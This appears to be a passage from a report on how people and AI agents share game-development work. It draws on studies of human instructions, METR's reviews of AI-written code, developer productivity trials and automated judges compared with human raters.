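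Four developers from two studios also tried the tool. They mostly liked its comments on contradictions and new features, but were less happy when it rewrote their pillars. One described the result after several rounds as "super watered down and abstract". Another had deliberately combined nature and technology as a twist, and complained that the model's feedback opposed having any twist and didn't address whether this one worked. A third tester's contradiction drew little comment. The developer who had called the result watered down said a contradiction can be an asset, as in a cosy game with an evil bank.

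The tool used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model that newer ones have long surpassed. A better model might evaluate the twist more carefully, but it still couldn't determine whether a contradiction was deliberate unless someone told it, just as an agent repairing a game can't always determine whether a slow enemy is a bug.

Handing over too many of these choices can also make the work less satisfying. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), a synthesis of earlier studies, describes a game jam based on ChatGPT. Participants valued getting ideas quickly, but some felt a weaker sense of authorship over their games. A studio might accept that if the games sold, but many people join game jams because they enjoy making things.

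### Judging whether it is enjoyable

Following the request was so easy in VibeJam that testing for it would hardly have helped the agent identify which games needed more work. A student could play the game and notice that it was dull. Willison did the same with *Battle Drones* before asking for more fun. For *Emberwick*, his role-playing game, he told the model that the buildings were great but the landscape was completely flat. Neither comment required knowing how to build a game.

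The main tests of whole games leave this judgment out. Dong and colleagues measure whether a game meets its specification, and Luo and colleagues point out that their scores don't measure whether a game is fun.

The VibeJam raters agreed only weakly with each other, which suggests that one person's enjoyment is an imperfect guide too. People making a game for themselves can rely on their own enjoyment. A developer who wants to sell a game needs to watch strangers play it, and that takes just as long when an agent builds the game faster.

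### Finding faults and saying what to change

*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments on human direction with 737 people. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in SVG, a format that describes images in code. In each round, a selector chose the better of the last two versions and an instructor explained how to improve it. A person or GPT-5 could fill either role, but GPT-5 always wrote the code. Other people then rated how closely the result matched the original.

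After the first round, the human-led and AI-led pictures were about equally good. Over 15 rounds, the human-led pictures improved by up to 23%, while the AI-led ones got worse. The table shows the average ratings for the last three rounds. The second and fourth figures are calculated from the differences Hu and colleagues report.

| Instructor | Selector | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
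| People | People | 2.70 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, so GPT-5 could take over the selecting without a clear loss. People mattered most in giving instructions. Their instructions averaged 18 words and focused on what to change, while GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the picture in detail. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help, so length alone wasn't the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 got closer to the human-led results when it filled both roles, but its pictures didn't improve over the rounds either.

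Short requests such as "Make it a LOT more fun" fit this pattern. But the experiment was easier than designing a game in one important way. The instructor could always see the picture that the code was supposed to produce, and nobody had to decide what to draw or whether it was enjoyable.

Agents can also improve their own work when they have clear requirements to test, as they did with the playtesting routine Game Completion Boost. The decline under GPT-5's direction may therefore be due more to older models and vague goals than to a permanent need for human instructions.

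### Deciding when it is finished

Agents often stop too early, and passing a set of tests is a poor reason to stop. METR (2026) studied this in March with open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. According to The Decoder, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automated tests. Many of the rejected changes didn't fix the underlying problem.

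The tests rejected valid work far less often than they passed faulty work. When METR had maintainers review a small set of changes that had failed, it found valid solutions for only one of 27 issues. A failed test was therefore good evidence that the work wasn't finished, but a pass was much weaker evidence that it was.

However, LeadDev reports that the same maintainers approved only 68% of human-written changes already known to be good. If they approved 50% of the AI-written ones, the AI's approval rate was about 74% of the rate for human-written changes. Not every rejected change was broken, since reviewers can be strict or disagree.

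The person in charge of a game also has to decide how much to build. The reference builders in CEGame-Bench had a target of 90 points, and a game jam team has a deadline. Without a target or deadline, an agent can stop before the first level works or keep adding levels to a game that needs only five.

### What checking costs

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

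Screen recordings showed that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 of the 119 minutes. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

These results are old, and later evidence points towards a speedup. In February, METR (2026) published an update on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, in which ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI and 47 new participants finished 4% faster. Neither result was statistically significant, with ranges from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second.

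The true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times as much. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

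Faster individual work can also create more work for the rest of a team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and industry data, cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had grown several times faster than output. This doesn't show that checking used up all the time AI had saved, because an activity that starts small can double and still take little time. The records also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in how the teams worked.

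Professional developers seem to accept much of this checking. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers planned before implementing and validated all the agents' output. Such work takes concentration, but half of the respondents to a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hoped agents would make development less mentally demanding.

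### How far this applies to games

The projects in Becker and colleagues' trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were ten years old. The developers had worked on them for five years on average and knew things about the code that nobody had written down. A new browser game has little in common with these projects. GPT-6 Astra's median game in 3D GameDev Arena had fewer than 3,000 lines. Becker and colleagues note that their results are compatible with a large speedup on small, new projects. A studio updating a game it has sold for years is much more like the developers in the trial.

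Playing a game can also take longer than reading a change to its code. If a game lasts an hour and an agent delivers eight changes a day, a person who plays it through after every change spends eight hours a day testing. Playing only the altered level is quicker, but the tester could miss a fault that the change caused elsewhere.

The evidence from game studios is mostly descriptive. One study in *Generative AI in Game Development* found that ChatGPT helped an independent studio with tasks outside its specialities but made errors and so needed close supervision. None of these studies measured how long people spent checking a game that an agent had built.

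### Can automated judges replace people?

Automated judges can compare many games cheaply and are fairly consistent, but a judge can be consistently too generous. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score the same recordings ten times, and in the cases they report, the scores typically varied by half a point or less out of 100.

The judge gave the 13 Kimi K2.6 games that people also scored an average of 26.0, while people gave them an average of 22.7. The gap varied with the type of game.

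| Type of game | Number of games | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card games | 5 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Idle games | 4 | 32.9 | 41.7 |
| Racing games | 4 | 17.4 | 19.8 |

The judge was more lenient on content by 5.4 points and on art by 5.8, but stricter by 5.9 on whether players could tell what was happening. The four idle games, in which progress continues with little input, account for about four fifths of the overall difference. With so few games, all from one model, the results can't show whether the judge favours some agents over others.

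A lenient judge is more of a problem when it decides whether an agent should stop than when it only ranks games, because a bias that affects all games equally doesn't change their ranking. If a team had accepted any game that scored at least 40, the average idle game would have passed with the judge and failed with people.

Other comparisons are more favourable. In CEGame-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of 120 images had a rank correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. The ratings covered only presentation, which Dong and colleagues left out when they compared the configurations because GPT-5.6 Sol had built some of the competing games.

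*VibeGame* (2026) tested a system for making games by having people play pairs of games and choose the better one. They preferred the system's games 72.7% of the time on average, and GPT-6.1 Sol also scored it above every competitor. But the players had read the full scoring criteria first, so this tested whether people and the model applied the same criteria similarly. People playing just for fun might have chosen differently. Although the players and the model agreed on which system was better overall, they may have disagreed on individual pairs.

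Hu and colleagues found a larger gap with GPT-5. It rated the animal pictures about two points higher than people did and scored the human-led and AI-led ones almost the same, although people clearly preferred the human-led ones. An automated judge can still save people time by rejecting games that don't start or are missing half their content, but players need to judge whether the remaining games are enjoyable.

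### Reading code, playing the game and approving a release

Willison's experience is the best argument against too much checking. He hadn't expected models to be able to design a compelling game, but he enjoyed his October games without reading any of their code. He still came up with the concepts, playtested the games and decided whether they were good enough.

People can direct an agent well without understanding the code it writes. In the VibeJam pilot, five programmers answered questions about small games they had just made with the agent. They were right 87.5% of the time about the games' features but only 62.5% of the time about which functions the code contained, when guessing would have scored 50%.

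That hardly matters for a game of tic-tac-toe, but it matters more when the project has to grow or handle other people's data. In the hypothetical platformer, playing the game would not reveal that the agent had copied the amulet's rule into three places. A programmer could spot the copies in minutes by reading the code, but would not learn from it that players found the chasm tedious.

When agents playtest a game, people have fewer faults to find. Someone who no longer has to test every menu and locked door can spend that time playing for enjoyment or watching others play. With Game Completion Boost, though, the games still fell well short of their design documents, so someone had to find the remaining faults.

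Approving a release means accepting responsibility for the faults that remain. It can also mean settling questions that playing the game or reading its code won't answer, such as whether the developer has the right to use the characters. Releases need more caution when mistakes are harder to reverse. *Spawn* can let agents update the live game because its system can quickly undo a bad release. But a developer whose update has overwritten players' saved games may be unable to recover them.
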